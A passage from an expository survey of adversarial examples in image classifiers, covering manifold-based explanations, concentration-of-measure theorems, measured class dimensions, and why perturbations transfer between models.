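They also compared attacks on and off the manifold. They estimated the manifold's directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Small changes to each number in the code give the directions in which the reconstruction can vary. They then ran PGD with every step confined to those directions, and again with every step perpendicular to them. The perpendicular attack needed perturbations only 1% to 3% longer than an unrestricted attack,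 while the attack along the manifold needed much longer ones.

| Images | Input dimensions | Estimated manifold dimensions | Length needed on the manifold, relative to unrestricted PGD | Length expected if the manifold's direction were irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The last column applies the formula √(d/m) for an attacker confined to a random subspace near a flat boundary. The measured lengths are of the same order as these values, so the manifold's low dimension alone could explain most of the difference between the two attacks. The directions of ordinary PGD perturbations also support this explanation. They were less perpendicular to the estimated manifold than random vectors would be on MNIST and ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where they were slightly more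 perpendicular.

These figures weaken much of the evidence from real images for the dimpled-manifold model, but they do not refute it. They suggest the weaker conclusion that training has done little to concentrate a network's sensitivity in the directions in which images vary. Leftover random weights would have that effect even if the decision boundary did not cling to the image manifold or form dimples around it. The estimates of the manifold are also crude, since the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet autoencoders were each trained on only two classes.

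The model is also hard to reconcile with the flatter boundaries that Paiton and colleagues measured after adversarial training. Shamir and colleagues argue that such training deepens the dimples, so the boundary must turn more sharply between neighbouring images. Both could be right if Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary away from these sharp turns.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

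Adversarial examples can also lie on the data manifold, as Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) found in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. To know exactly where the manifold was, they generated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, using a program that shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated each letter by random amounts. An image is on this manifold if the program can produce it.

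They first ran an ordinary PGD attack on the pixels. For nearly every adversarial example, the original was the closest image of the same letter and typeface that the program could produce, so the perturbation had moved the image almost straight off the manifold. They then attacked the program's settings instead of the pixels. This produced letters with a slightly different slant, size or position, which the network misclassified even though the program had drawn the correct letter. These examples were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones.

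For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, Stutz and colleagues replaced the program with image generators trained on each class. Some of the changes made sense to a person, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. But how close the examples are to the real manifold depends on the generator's accuracy, and most of the altered faces were not very realistic.

Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the number grew, test error and the success rate of attacks on the manifold fell, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. Adversarial examples on the manifold therefore behave like test errors that a search has found. Their existence refutes the claim that every adversarial example lies off the manifold, but it does not explain ordinary adversarial examples.

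The result also counts against Tanay and Griffin's conjecture about deep networks, because extra data should have reduced vulnerability if overfitting were its main cause. It fits better with the proof by Melamed and colleagues, because training images cannot change a network's weights in directions in which none of the images vary, no matter how many images there are.

### How many dimensions a class fills

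*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, March 2026) studies the set of all inputs, not just natural images, that a network confidently assigns to a class. The paper calls this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class, and uses a probability threshold of 0.9 for CIFAR-10. To sample the set, the researchers start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly adjust it to raise the class probability until it passes the threshold.

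They measure dimension mainly with the participation ratio,

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

where the λⱼ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If all the variance lies in one direction the ratio is 1, and if it is spread evenly over 3,072 directions the ratio is 3,072. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060. For the natural images in a class it was about 10, and a second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a ratio of more than 130,000 out of 150,528.

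Salvatore and colleagues propose that this causes adversarial examples. If the inputs that a network labels "cat" fill almost the whole space, every image of a dog must be close to some of them. They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most from the RobustBench leaderboard, and found that networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional classes. Even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250. Samples from most classes looked like noise, but samples from a few of the lowest-dimensional classes in the most robust networks showed recognisable animals. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognisable deer from a class with a ratio of 80.

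The evidence for a causal link is much weaker. It comes from a simplified model in which a class is an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's root-mean-square radius. The first term shrinks as d grows. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one, so the distance itself falls from about 22 to 7. The model gets the direction of the effect right, but even its closest ellipsoid is nearly thirty times as far away as the 0.25 that was enough for almost every image in Paiton and colleagues' ordinary network.

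The dimension of a class region also does not by itself determine how close the region is to an input. The linear classifier for the half-noise images is robust, even though each of its class regions is half of the input space and has all 10,000 dimensions.

The sampling method may also account for part of the correlation, because robust networks are harder to fool. The search starts from uniform noise, which has equal variance in every direction and therefore a theoretical participation ratio of 3,072. Estimated from a million images, as in the study, the ratio would be about 3,063. An ordinary network's ratio is almost the same, at 3,060, possibly because the search reaches 90% confidence before it has changed the noise very much. In a robust network the search has to change the image more, so the network's gradients have more influence on the result.

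However, starting from noise cannot explain ratios as low as 250, so the searches in robust networks do end in a much narrower range of images. Salvatore and colleagues also started some searches from natural images and found slightly shorter distances than from noise, but they did not use these searches to measure dimension. Nobody trained any of the 18 networks specifically to reduce the dimension of its classes, so the correlation does not show whether doing so would improve robustness.

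An earlier study with two of the same researchers, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), started from training images instead of noise. It took an image from another class and searched for the target class within a random flat slice through that image, adding dimensions to the slice until the search could reach a probability of 50%. Two flat subspaces generally meet only if their dimensions add up to at least those of the whole space, so a class that a small slice can reach must itself have many dimensions. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, every class had more than 3,000, which suggests that the high figure does not depend on starting from noise.

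But among the networks that Fort and colleagues compared, those with higher-dimensional classes tended to be more resistant to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. Larger training sets also raised the dimension, and random labels lowered it. Fort and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks, and they measured dimension differently, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that the link between dimension and robustness depends on how researchers measure both.

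## Whether high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable

In 2018, several groups of theorists proved that, for certain kinds of data, every classifier with many inputs is vulnerable to small perturbations. Their proofs all use the same fact about high-dimensional spaces. The results would explain why the decision boundary is so close to most images if photographs were spread through their space as evenly as the data in the theorems, but measurements suggest that they aren't.

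### Concentration of measure

On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the southern hemisphere and a strip 0.1 wide to the north of it cover about 55% of the surface. In 500 dimensions, they cover at least 94.8%. In 150,528 dimensions, the hemisphere and a strip only 0.01 wide cover more than 99.9%. This happens because a typical coordinate of a random point on the sphere is about 1/√n in n dimensions, so when n is large, almost every point is close to the equator.

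An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes grow least when they expand, shows that no set covering half of the sphere gains less area than a hemisphere when both expand by the same distance. Almost every point on a high-dimensional sphere is therefore close to any set that covers half of it. This property, called concentration of measure, also occurs in cubes, normal distributions and many other high-dimensional spaces. The concentration function α(b) is the largest share of a space that can be further than b from a set containing at least half of that space. On the sphere, α(b) is at most √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)b²/2).

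If a classifier assigns a class to no more than half of the sphere, the other labels cover at least half. Almost every point then either has another label or is close to a point that does, whatever the shape of the decision boundary.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

What such a theorem proves depends on its definition of an adversarial example. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three definitions. Let h be the classifier, c the true labelling, x the original input and x′ the altered one.

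- Prediction change: the classifier changes its answer, h(x′) ≠ h(x).
- Error region: the classifier is wrong about the altered input, h(x′) ≠ c(x′).
- Corrupted instance: the classifier no longer gives the original's true label, h(x′) ≠ c(x).

The definitions agree if the classifier is right about x and the perturbation doesn't change the true label. This normally holds for photographs with invisible perturbations, but a theorem may allow larger perturbations. A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, but under the other two it has them wherever an input lies near the true border between classes, where the perturbation would change a person's answer too.

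### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a problem in which they knew the data distribution exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere the point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

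They then ran PGD, moving each point back onto its own sphere after every step so that its true label never changed. The attack found errors an average of only 0.18 away from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The researchers proved that a classifier with an error rate of μ on the inner sphere has an average distance to the nearest error of at most about

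Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal distribution has a share μ left in its upper tail. For an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises it only to 0.23. Gilmer and his co-authors trained 60 networks of three architectures, and while the error rates were still high enough to measure, the distances were close to this limit.

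The theorem does not rule out a classifier that makes no errors, and training produced one. Its score is Σαᵢzᵢ² − 1, where the zᵢ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. It makes no errors if each of the 500 coefficients αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on 50 million points, all the coefficients were in this range, so the network had no adversarial examples.

After the model was trained on only a million points, most of its coefficients were outside the range, although its estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. On a random point, the errors from coefficients that are too large and too small average out, but an attacker can move the point along selected axes so that they don't. When training started from a perfect solution, the average loss fell further, but adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps. *A Spectral View of Adversarially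 Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that gives a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

### From a few errors to errors near almost every input

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends this result to every space with concentration of measure. It uses the error-region definition, and its proof has two steps.

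1. Let the classifier be wrong on a share μ of inputs, and choose b so that α(b) is less than μ. Suppose that at least half of all inputs were further than b from every error. By concentration, all but a share α(b) of the space would be within b of that half. The errors make up more than α(b), so some of them would be too, which is a contradiction. More than half of all inputs are therefore within b of an error.
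2. These inputs themselves make up more than half of the space, so concentration applies again. A further distance b₂ brings all but a share α(b₂) of inputs within reach of an error.

The theorem covers any data with n independent features when distance is the number of features changed. Diochnos and colleagues calculated how many bit flips are enough to cause errors when the inputs are strings of n random bits. An attacker who can flip about 1.17√n bits raises the error rate from 1% to 50%, and one who can flip 2.34√n raises it to 99%. For 10,000 bits, that is 117 and 234 flips.

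The hardest error region to reach is a set like the 1% of strings with the most ones. Strings average 5,000 ones, with a standard deviation of 50, so this region starts about 116 ones above the average.

These proofs show only that a perturbation exists. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can also find one in polynomial time in some concentrated spaces, unless the initial error rate is negligible. But the result for independent features does not apply directly to photographs, because their pixels are far from independent.

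### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, took a step towards realistic images. They assumed that a program produces each image from d random numbers with a standard normal distribution. They also assumed that the program is smooth, so that moving these numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt. If no class contains more than half of the images, the classifier changes its answer within a distance η of a random image with probability at least

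1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/2L²)

For η = 2L this is 83%. If we scale the images to have the same average length as the random inputs, about √d, then with L = 1 the perturbation is 20% of the length of a typical image when d = 100 and 2% when d = 10,000.

The generator can also produce the altered image. The theorem holds for any classifier, including a person. If small perturbations cannot fool people, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both smooth and high-dimensional.

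For a generator trained on CIFAR-10 with d = 100, the bound implies that at least a quarter of images have a perturbation that fools the classifier and is no longer than 10% of the image's length. In practice, a quarter of images needed no more than 0.02% on an ordinary network and 0.2% on an adversarially trained one, which is still only one-fiftieth of the bound.

Much of the excess came from perturbations that leave the generator's range. When the attacker had to stay within it, the figure for the ordinary network rose from 0.02% to 0.59%. Fawzi and co-authors proved that a classifier can reduce this gap to a factor of two by first replacing each input with the nearest image the generator can produce.

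### A bound for pixels in a cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, did without a generator. Their theorem covers any images with values between 0 and 1, which are points in a cube of n dimensions. Let U be the highest probability density of a class, where a uniform distribution over the cube has density 1, and suppose that the classifier assigns the class at most half of the cube. A random image of the class is then either already misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

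1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

The original statement has 2π instead of π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof.

The argument is the same as for the sphere. The other labels fill at least half of the cube, so the region further than ε from all of them has very little volume. Because the class's density is bounded, most of the class lies outside that region.

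With U = 1 and ε = 1, exp(−π) is 0.0432, and dividing by 2π gives 0.0069, so the probability is at least 99.3% in any number of dimensions. An L2 change of 1 averages 4.6 brightness steps per value in a CIFAR-10 image and 0.7 in a 224-by-224-pixel image. The bound is much weaker for L-infinity attacks. At the common budget of 8/255, it is negative even with U = 1 and so gives no guarantee.

But U = 1 doesn't describe a useful problem. A density of at most 1 on a cube of volume 1 must be uniform, so every image would be random noise and all classes would look the same. Two classes that divide the cube evenly between them have U = 2, which gives 98.6%.

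Real classes fill far less of the cube. If each value in a class's images stays within half of its possible range, the class's volume is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so U is at least 2ⁿ. For a CIFAR-10 image, the bound is then negative until ε reaches about 26, an average change per value of nearly half the range from black to white. If U grows like exp(λn), the average change must exceed about √(λ/π) before the bound guarantees anything, and raising the resolution does not lower this threshold.

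Shafahi and colleagues recognised that the bound becomes uninformative when densities are very large. If images lie on a thin manifold, U is infinite, so they suggested adding a little random noise to each pixel to give the data some volume. This makes U finite, but it can still be as high as 10ⁿ if the noise covers a tenth of the pixel range. The bound may then give no guarantee for average changes below 86% of the range.

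They also proved that resolution alone does not affect whether adversarial examples can be avoided. Replacing every pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of b by b identical pixels increases the L2 perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier by exactly a factor of b, so the change per pixel stays the same. In experiments, adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts, but ordinary networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. This agrees with Tanay and Griffin's test on enlarged digits and indicates that ordinary training causes the added vulnerability.

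The kind of image made a bigger difference. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 image, but CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the photographs being more complex, which spreads them out and lowers U. Another explanation could be that the photographs' classes are closer together, which the comparison doesn't control for.

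### How small, separate classes escape

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist for an L2 budget of ε only if at least one class has nearly all its images in a volume of at most a constant times exp(−nε), where n is the dimension of the data. This is because the images that resist attack lie at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to their class, and in high dimensions very little of a region's volume is that far inside. For example, shrinking the radius of a unit ball in 500 dimensions by a tenth leaves only about 10⁻²³ of its volume.

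Pal and his co-authors also require the classes to be separated, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Suppose each class has a set that contains all but a share δ of its images, and at most a share γ of the class's images lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier is wrong under attack on at most a share δ + γ of images. When the sets are far enough apart, this classifier gives each class's label to every point within ε of that class's set.

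One of their examples is a sphere on which the first class lies within 0.1 of a pole, at a distance chosen uniformly between 0 and 0.1. The second class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The first class is infinitely dense at the pole, so Shafahi and colleagues' bound for that class is vacuous. A flat boundary at a distance of 0.1 from the pole is robust, because an attacker who can move points by up to 0.01 can reach it from only a tenth of the first class and, in high dimensions, from almost none of the second.

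This does not contradict the earlier theorems, which assume data that are more spread out. Pal and colleagues point to human vision as an existing robust classifier, which suggests that natural images have small, dense classes. Their theorem does not provide a way to find a robust classifier or specify the amount of data or network size it would need.

### What real images allow

Researchers have also tested whether concentration could explain why actual networks are vulnerable. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a region that contains 1% of MNIST digits but is far from the rest. They chose the region beyond a cutoff along the direction in which the digits vary most, and the average distance to it was 6.59. A convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of 1.3 to its nearest error, so its errors were about five times closer than they had to be, given the data.

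*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of search into a general method and concluded that concentration was not the only cause of vulnerability. For CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, it found an error region that would give a classifier an error rate of 18.1% under attack. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) found a better-placed region that lowers this rate to 6.3%.

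Concentration therefore permits a robust accuracy of 93.7%, while one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 comparison of class dimensions reached 71%. However, the higher figure assumes a hypothetical classifier that is correct on every image outside this error region, and Prescott and his co-authors do not know whether any training method could produce one.

### The same photographs at several resolutions

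In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the role of dimension on larger images. They used photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, photographs of food in 30 classes, and AI-generated images that the classifier had to attribute to one of ten generators. They reduced each image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. For each dataset and resolution, they trained four architectures, once without a defence and once with each of three defences, for a total of 192 networks.

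They first estimated how much space each class occupies by fitting a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and expressed the box's volume as exp(−λn). As the images grew from 32 to 96 pixels a side, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for the seeds, from 0.82 to 2.27 for food and from 1.28 to 2.70 for the generated images. Even at λ = 0.80, Shafahi and colleagues' bound guarantees nothing until the average change reaches half of the pixel range, whereas the attacks needed less than 3%.

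The volumes are rough estimates. The method needs more images than there are dimensions, so the researchers rotated, cropped and filtered the originals to make at least 30,000 variants per class. For the seeds, there were only 300 originals per class. A box around all the food images together also had a λ of 1.86 at the highest resolution. The volume is therefore small in large part because the images are photographs, and its size is little evidence that the classes are well separated, which Pal and colleagues' theorem also requires.

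Attacks became easier as resolution rose, although the theorems did not apply. The table shows the perturbation size that was enough to fool the most robust network at each resolution on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The sizes are converted from the published squared errors into average brightness steps per value and total L2 length.

| Images | Steps per value, 64 pixels | Steps per value, 400 pixels | L2 length, 64 pixels | L2 length, 400 pixels |
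|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change per value fell, but the total length of the change rose. With 39 times as many values, the squared error per value fell by factors between 6 and 23. It would have fallen by a factor of 39 if the same total length had been enough at every resolution, as the cube theorem implies for a fixed U. If the added pixels had been copies of existing ones, the limit for the best possible classifier would not have fallen at all.

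One of the four architectures uses the CLIP image encoder, which resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so the network always had the same number of inputs. On the seeds, fooling the undefended version still took a tenth as much squared error at 400 pixels as at 64. Because the number of inputs was fixed, the difference must come from the extra detail in the images or from the attacker's control over more pixels.

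Malekzadeh Goradel and her co-authors also extended the cube theorem to targeted attacks. If every class occupies at least a fixed share V₀ of the cube, reaching a chosen class requires an extra L2 distance of about √(ln(1/V₀)/π). With ten equal classes, this is about 0.86 at any resolution, so it becomes negligible relative to the images' L2 norm as resolution increases.

The theorem assumes the same limit on density as the untargeted one, so it does not apply to these images, but the experiments showed a similar trend. As the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels, the squared error for a targeted attack, averaged over target classes, fell from 3.8 to 2.3 times that of an untargeted attack for the seeds, and from 3.6 to 2.6 times for food. For the generated images, the ratio fell at first but ended higher than it started, at 3.9, although the absolute difference between the two errors shrank.

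### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply concentration to a distribution that the researcher controls. They add normally distributed noise to an image and count how often the network is wrong. Noise with a standard deviation of σ per value moves an image only about σ towards or away from a flat boundary, so an error rate of μ implies that the boundary is at a distance of

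σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the distance to the nearest error is 0.23. The noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 5.5, so the noisy copies are about 24 times as far from the image as the nearest error.

For a boundary of any shape, the isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies are within this distance of an error. The assumption about the distribution is true by construction for the noisy copies, but not for natural images. The guarantee does not extend to the original image, but the boundaries of real networks are flat enough in most directions that the formula predicts the image's distance from an error reasonably well.

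The formula may also explain why training on noise did so little in Sutton and colleagues' experiment. Reducing the error rate in noise from 1% to 0.01% moves a flat boundary from 2.33σ to 3.72σ away, an increase of only about 60%. Ford and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained on noise still made many errors in the noise around most test images.

Noise training worked much better in *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022), which used an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between the classes and nearly unlimited training data. The remaining test errors were mostly close to the true boundary, on images that people also find difficult, but adversarial examples occurred almost everywhere. Restricting the attacker to the data manifold removed 90% of them, and training with noise had a similar effect. The adversarial examples that remained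 were also mostly near the true boundary.

In that task, therefore, most adversarial examples came from how the network had learned to treat inputs off the manifold, and the data did not make them unavoidable. For photographs, the question is still open. No theorem rules out a robust classifier, but nobody has proved that the classes are far enough apart for one to exist. The very short distances from inputs to adversarial examples are so far an empirical finding about current trained networks. High dimension makes such short distances possible but does not by itself explain them.

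## Why one perturbation fools several models

An adversarial example computed on one model often fools another with different weights, a different architecture or even different training data. Researchers call this transfer. It makes black-box attacks much easier. It is also evidence about the cause of adversarial examples, because an accident of one network's training should not reappear in another.

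### The first transfer results

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported this effect along with the original discovery of adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They computed small perturbations that made one model misclassify every MNIST training image, then tested other models on the altered images. The table gives the error rates of four of these models. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel.

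| Model used to compute the perturbations | Distortion | Linear, light penalty | Network, 100 units per layer | Network, 200 units per layer | Autoencoder-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, light penalty | 0.062 | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, heavy penalty | 0.14 | 71.9% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| Network, 100 units per layer | 0.058 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| Network, 200 units per layer | 0.065 | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
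| Autoencoder-based | 0.086 | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

Transfer was very uneven. Perturbations from the larger network fooled the lightly penalised linear classifier on 38.2% of images, but the classifier's perturbations fooled the larger network on only 3.9%. Perturbations from the heavily penalised linear classifier transferred best, but they were about twice as large as most of the others.

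In a second experiment, Szegedy and his co-authors split the MNIST training images in half, then trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other. Perturbations computed on either of the first two networks fooled the third on only 5% to 6% of test images, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the rates rose to 43% and 22%, while random noise of that size still caused an error rate below 3%. The enlarged perturbations transferred between the two networks trained on the same half at least 96% of the time. The networks therefore share weaknesses even when they have no training images in common, but transfer is much stronger when they are trained on the same images.

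### Attacks through a substitute model

An attacker without access to a model's weights can use transfer as follows:

1. Collect inputs for the same task, and label them by querying the target model if no labels are available.
2. Train a substitute model on them.
3. Compute adversarial examples on the substitute with any white-box attack.
4. Submit them to the target.

The 2013 attack on PDF malware detectors worked this way. The attacker needs queries only to train the substitute, and can then attack any number of inputs. By contrast, a score-based attack can need thousands of queries for each image.

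In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker can also use queries to make the substitute a close copy of the target. The attack then works on any target vulnerable to a white-box attacker, even if perturbations rarely transfer between independently trained models.

### Resemblance to one linear classifier

Goodfellow and colleagues tried to explain transfer with their linear theory. They proposed that differently trained networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. Such a classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the data, so the best perturbation also points in roughly the same direction.

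If this is right, different models should give the same wrong answer. The researchers computed adversarial digits on a maxout network and ran the ones that fooled it through two shallow models. Softmax regression, which is linear apart from its last step, gave the same wrong label as the maxout network on 54.6% of them. The radial-basis network, which is much less linear, did so on 16.0%. These figures also depend on how often each shallow model made an error. On the digits that the shallow model also got wrong, softmax regression gave the maxout network's label 84.6% of the time, and the radial-basis network did so 54.3% of the time.

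Both figures are far above the one in nine expected by chance, and the more linear model agreed more often. But some agreement would occur even without a shared linear classifier, because a damaged 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0. The radial-basis network also agreed with softmax regression 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as a sign that it too behaves partly linearly. They did not claim that their hypothesis explained every shared mistake.

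The 2013 table is a problem for the simplest version of this account. If the sigmoid networks closely resembled a linear classifier, perturbations made for that classifier should have fooled them much more often than 2% to 4% of the time. For larger images, the survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) cites evidence that ImageNet models do not have similar weights, and suggests that such similarity may be limited to small datasets like MNIST and CIFAR-10.

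Averaging several networks removes little of the shared weakness. When Goodfellow and colleagues designed adversarial examples against one member of their twelve-network ensemble instead of all twelve, the ensemble's error rate fell only from 91.1% to 87.9%.

### Shared directions and neighbouring boundaries

Two models with dissimilar weights can share adversarial examples if their decision boundaries are close together. Tramèr and colleagues measured this on MNIST, starting with the number of perpendicular directions in which an attack succeeds.

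Let g be the input gradient, ε the L2 budget and γ the rise in loss that the attacker needs. To first order, a full step along the gradient raises the loss by ε‖g‖. A full step in another direction is enough if its component along the gradient is at least a fraction

α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

of its length. The squares of these fractions over a set of perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 1/α² directions can qualify. Tramèr and colleagues proved that an attacker can always construct that many, rounded down, up to the dimension of the input. If the budget is five times the length needed along the gradient, α is 1/5 and there are 25 directions.

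With an L2 budget of 5, they found an average of 44 successful directions per image on one fully connected network, of which 25 also fooled a second, deeper one. Random combinations of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For a pair of convolutional networks, the averages were only 15 and 2. These figures depend on the budget as well as the networks, because the theoretical count grows with the square of the budget. The budget was large, at about 0.18 per pixel, three times the typical distortion in the 2013 experiments.

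They then compared the distance from an image to one model's boundary with the gap between that boundary and another model's in the same direction. For most pairs of models, the gap was smaller, whether the direction led towards an adversarial example, a real image of another class or a random input. In the adversarial direction, the average distance to one neural network's boundary was 1.64, and the average gap between it and another network's was 0.32. A perturbation about 20% longer than the minimum would therefore typically cross both boundaries, which explains why lengthening the perturbations helped so much in 2013. When the second network was adversarially trained, the average gap was 0.63, still well within the perturbation budget.

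Some perturbations fool several models even though they are computed from the data alone. For MNIST 3s and 7s, Tramèr and colleagues shifted each image a distance of 4 in the direction from its own class average to the other class's average. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. On Android malware data, the same idea reduced a neural network's accuracy from over 94% to 72% by changing, on average, fewer than ten of 1,000 binary features.

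Transfer isn't inevitable, and it is weak between speech recognisers. Tramèr and colleagues built an image problem in which transfer fails completely. They altered two central pixels in each digit so that the pair had opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A linear model cannot use this clue, because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values to identify the class. Before the change, perturbations transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, both models were still easy to attack, but they had learned different clues, so an ordinary gradient attack fooled only the linear model and flipping the signs of the two pixels fooled only the quadratic one.

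### Features that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that transfer occurs because networks learn the same fragile clues from the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of

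y·f(x)

is positive, so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average is still positive after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation of each input. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. The earlier example of a classifier that adds up 10,000 very weak pixel clues relies on such a feature.

Ordinary training teaches a network to use any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it. If photographs contain predictive patterns too faint to notice, the network will use them, and an attacker can alter them to change its prediction. Other networks trained on similar photographs will learn many of the same patterns, so the same perturbation can fool them too.

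To test whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues carried out this experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule such as "the next class in the list".
3. They computed a small targeted perturbation that made the classifier give the target class.
4. They labelled the altered image with that target class. To a person, an image of a dog might now simply carry the wrong label "cat".
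5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images and labels.
6. They tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target classes set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The training set contained no image that looked like a dog and was labelled "dog", yet the new classifier recognised unaltered dogs. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a classifier could fit that training set by recognising the visible dog and answering "cat", but it would then get almost every test image wrong. The 43.7% accuracy is also far above the 10% expected by chance with ten classes. This result is hard to explain if perturbations exploit only accidents of the first network's training, because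 such accidents would not help to classify new photographs.

The researchers also trained five architectures on perturbed images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often after ordinary training. The theory predicts this correlation, but the comparison covers only five architectures.

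In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the fragile features. They altered images until each produced the same internal activations in an adversarially trained network as an original training image did, then trained an ordinary classifier on the altered images. The classifier had good clean accuracy and some robustness. But Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, and robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Filtering the data therefore removes much less of the vulnerability than the theory might suggest.

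### How much the relabelling experiment proves

The perturbations may also have carried some visible information. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target version. This objection is weaker for the fixed-rule version, where the robust features mostly point to the wrong answer.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it too generalised to the original test set. Wallace regards the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. In the random-target version, however, only the perturbation connects an image to its new label, so the perturbation must carry some information about the class.

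A different objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who constructed adversarial examples without such information. The attack looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

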